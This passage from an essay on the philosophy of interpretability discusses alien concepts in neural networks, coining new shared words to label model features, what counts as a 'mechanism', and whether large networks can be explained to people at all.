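Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a model may use concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these with effort and good explanations, but others, which the two researchers call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose new words that people and models could share.

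Suppose researchers find a feature that is active on apologies, bankruptcy notices and the last pages of novels. "Endings" is too broad a label and "regret" too narrow, so they coin the word "fole" and learn to use it from examples. If they agree on which new texts are fole, and the feature is active on just those texts, the word works as a label for it. But sooner or later the feature will be active on a text that all the researchers say isn't fole. They could decide that the feature was active in error, or that they haven't yet learned the concept. Examples alone don't settle which is right, just as past sums alone don't settle whether someone meant plus or quus.

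The proposal to coin new words for machine concepts concedes more to the critics than any other. A new word has no settled meaning until its users consistently use it the same way, so anyone who coins one is trying to start a convention. This convention would be unusual because the network being studied would be one of the parties to it.

#### Whether this is still mechanistic interpretability

Influence functions support causal claims, so they fit the narrow technical use of "mechanistic" that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. A purely behavioural study can provide evidence about a mechanism, but it doesn't fit even the broad technical use. Someone might need a new word to state an explanation, but the word is not itself an explanation.

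Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition excludes explanations that cite training data, users or other models. They still see some value in such explanations, and an opportunity for a new field that would study whole systems.

The critics' general argument depends on how broadly the field defines "mechanism". If the field keeps the strict definition, researchers should give up the constitutive claim about reference and convention. If it widens the definition, the critics would have to show that even a wide mechanism leaves something out. They could still argue that no causal account determines which uses of a word are correct.

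### Whether networks are too complex to explain

A separate dispute is about whether researchers can explain large networks at all. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that systems this complex probably can't be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is "reductionist", arguing that mechanisms exist at many levels and a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to favour the lowest. This is a good answer to the claim that researchers must work upwards from single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that an explanation short enough for people to understand exists at any level.

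The field needs an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided its complexity falls within a certain class. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people time, good explanations and aids to memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they leave the definition of the complexity class to later work. They say that if even the weak form is false, researchers should consider working on something else.

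The critics' argument about meaning doesn't depend on the pessimists being right. Even if the strong principle were true and researchers had a complete, readable explanation of every model, they couldn't use it to tell the twin models apart. If networks turned out to be too complicated to understand, that wouldn't prove the critics right either, because a model's words would still have internal causes, even if people couldn't follow them.
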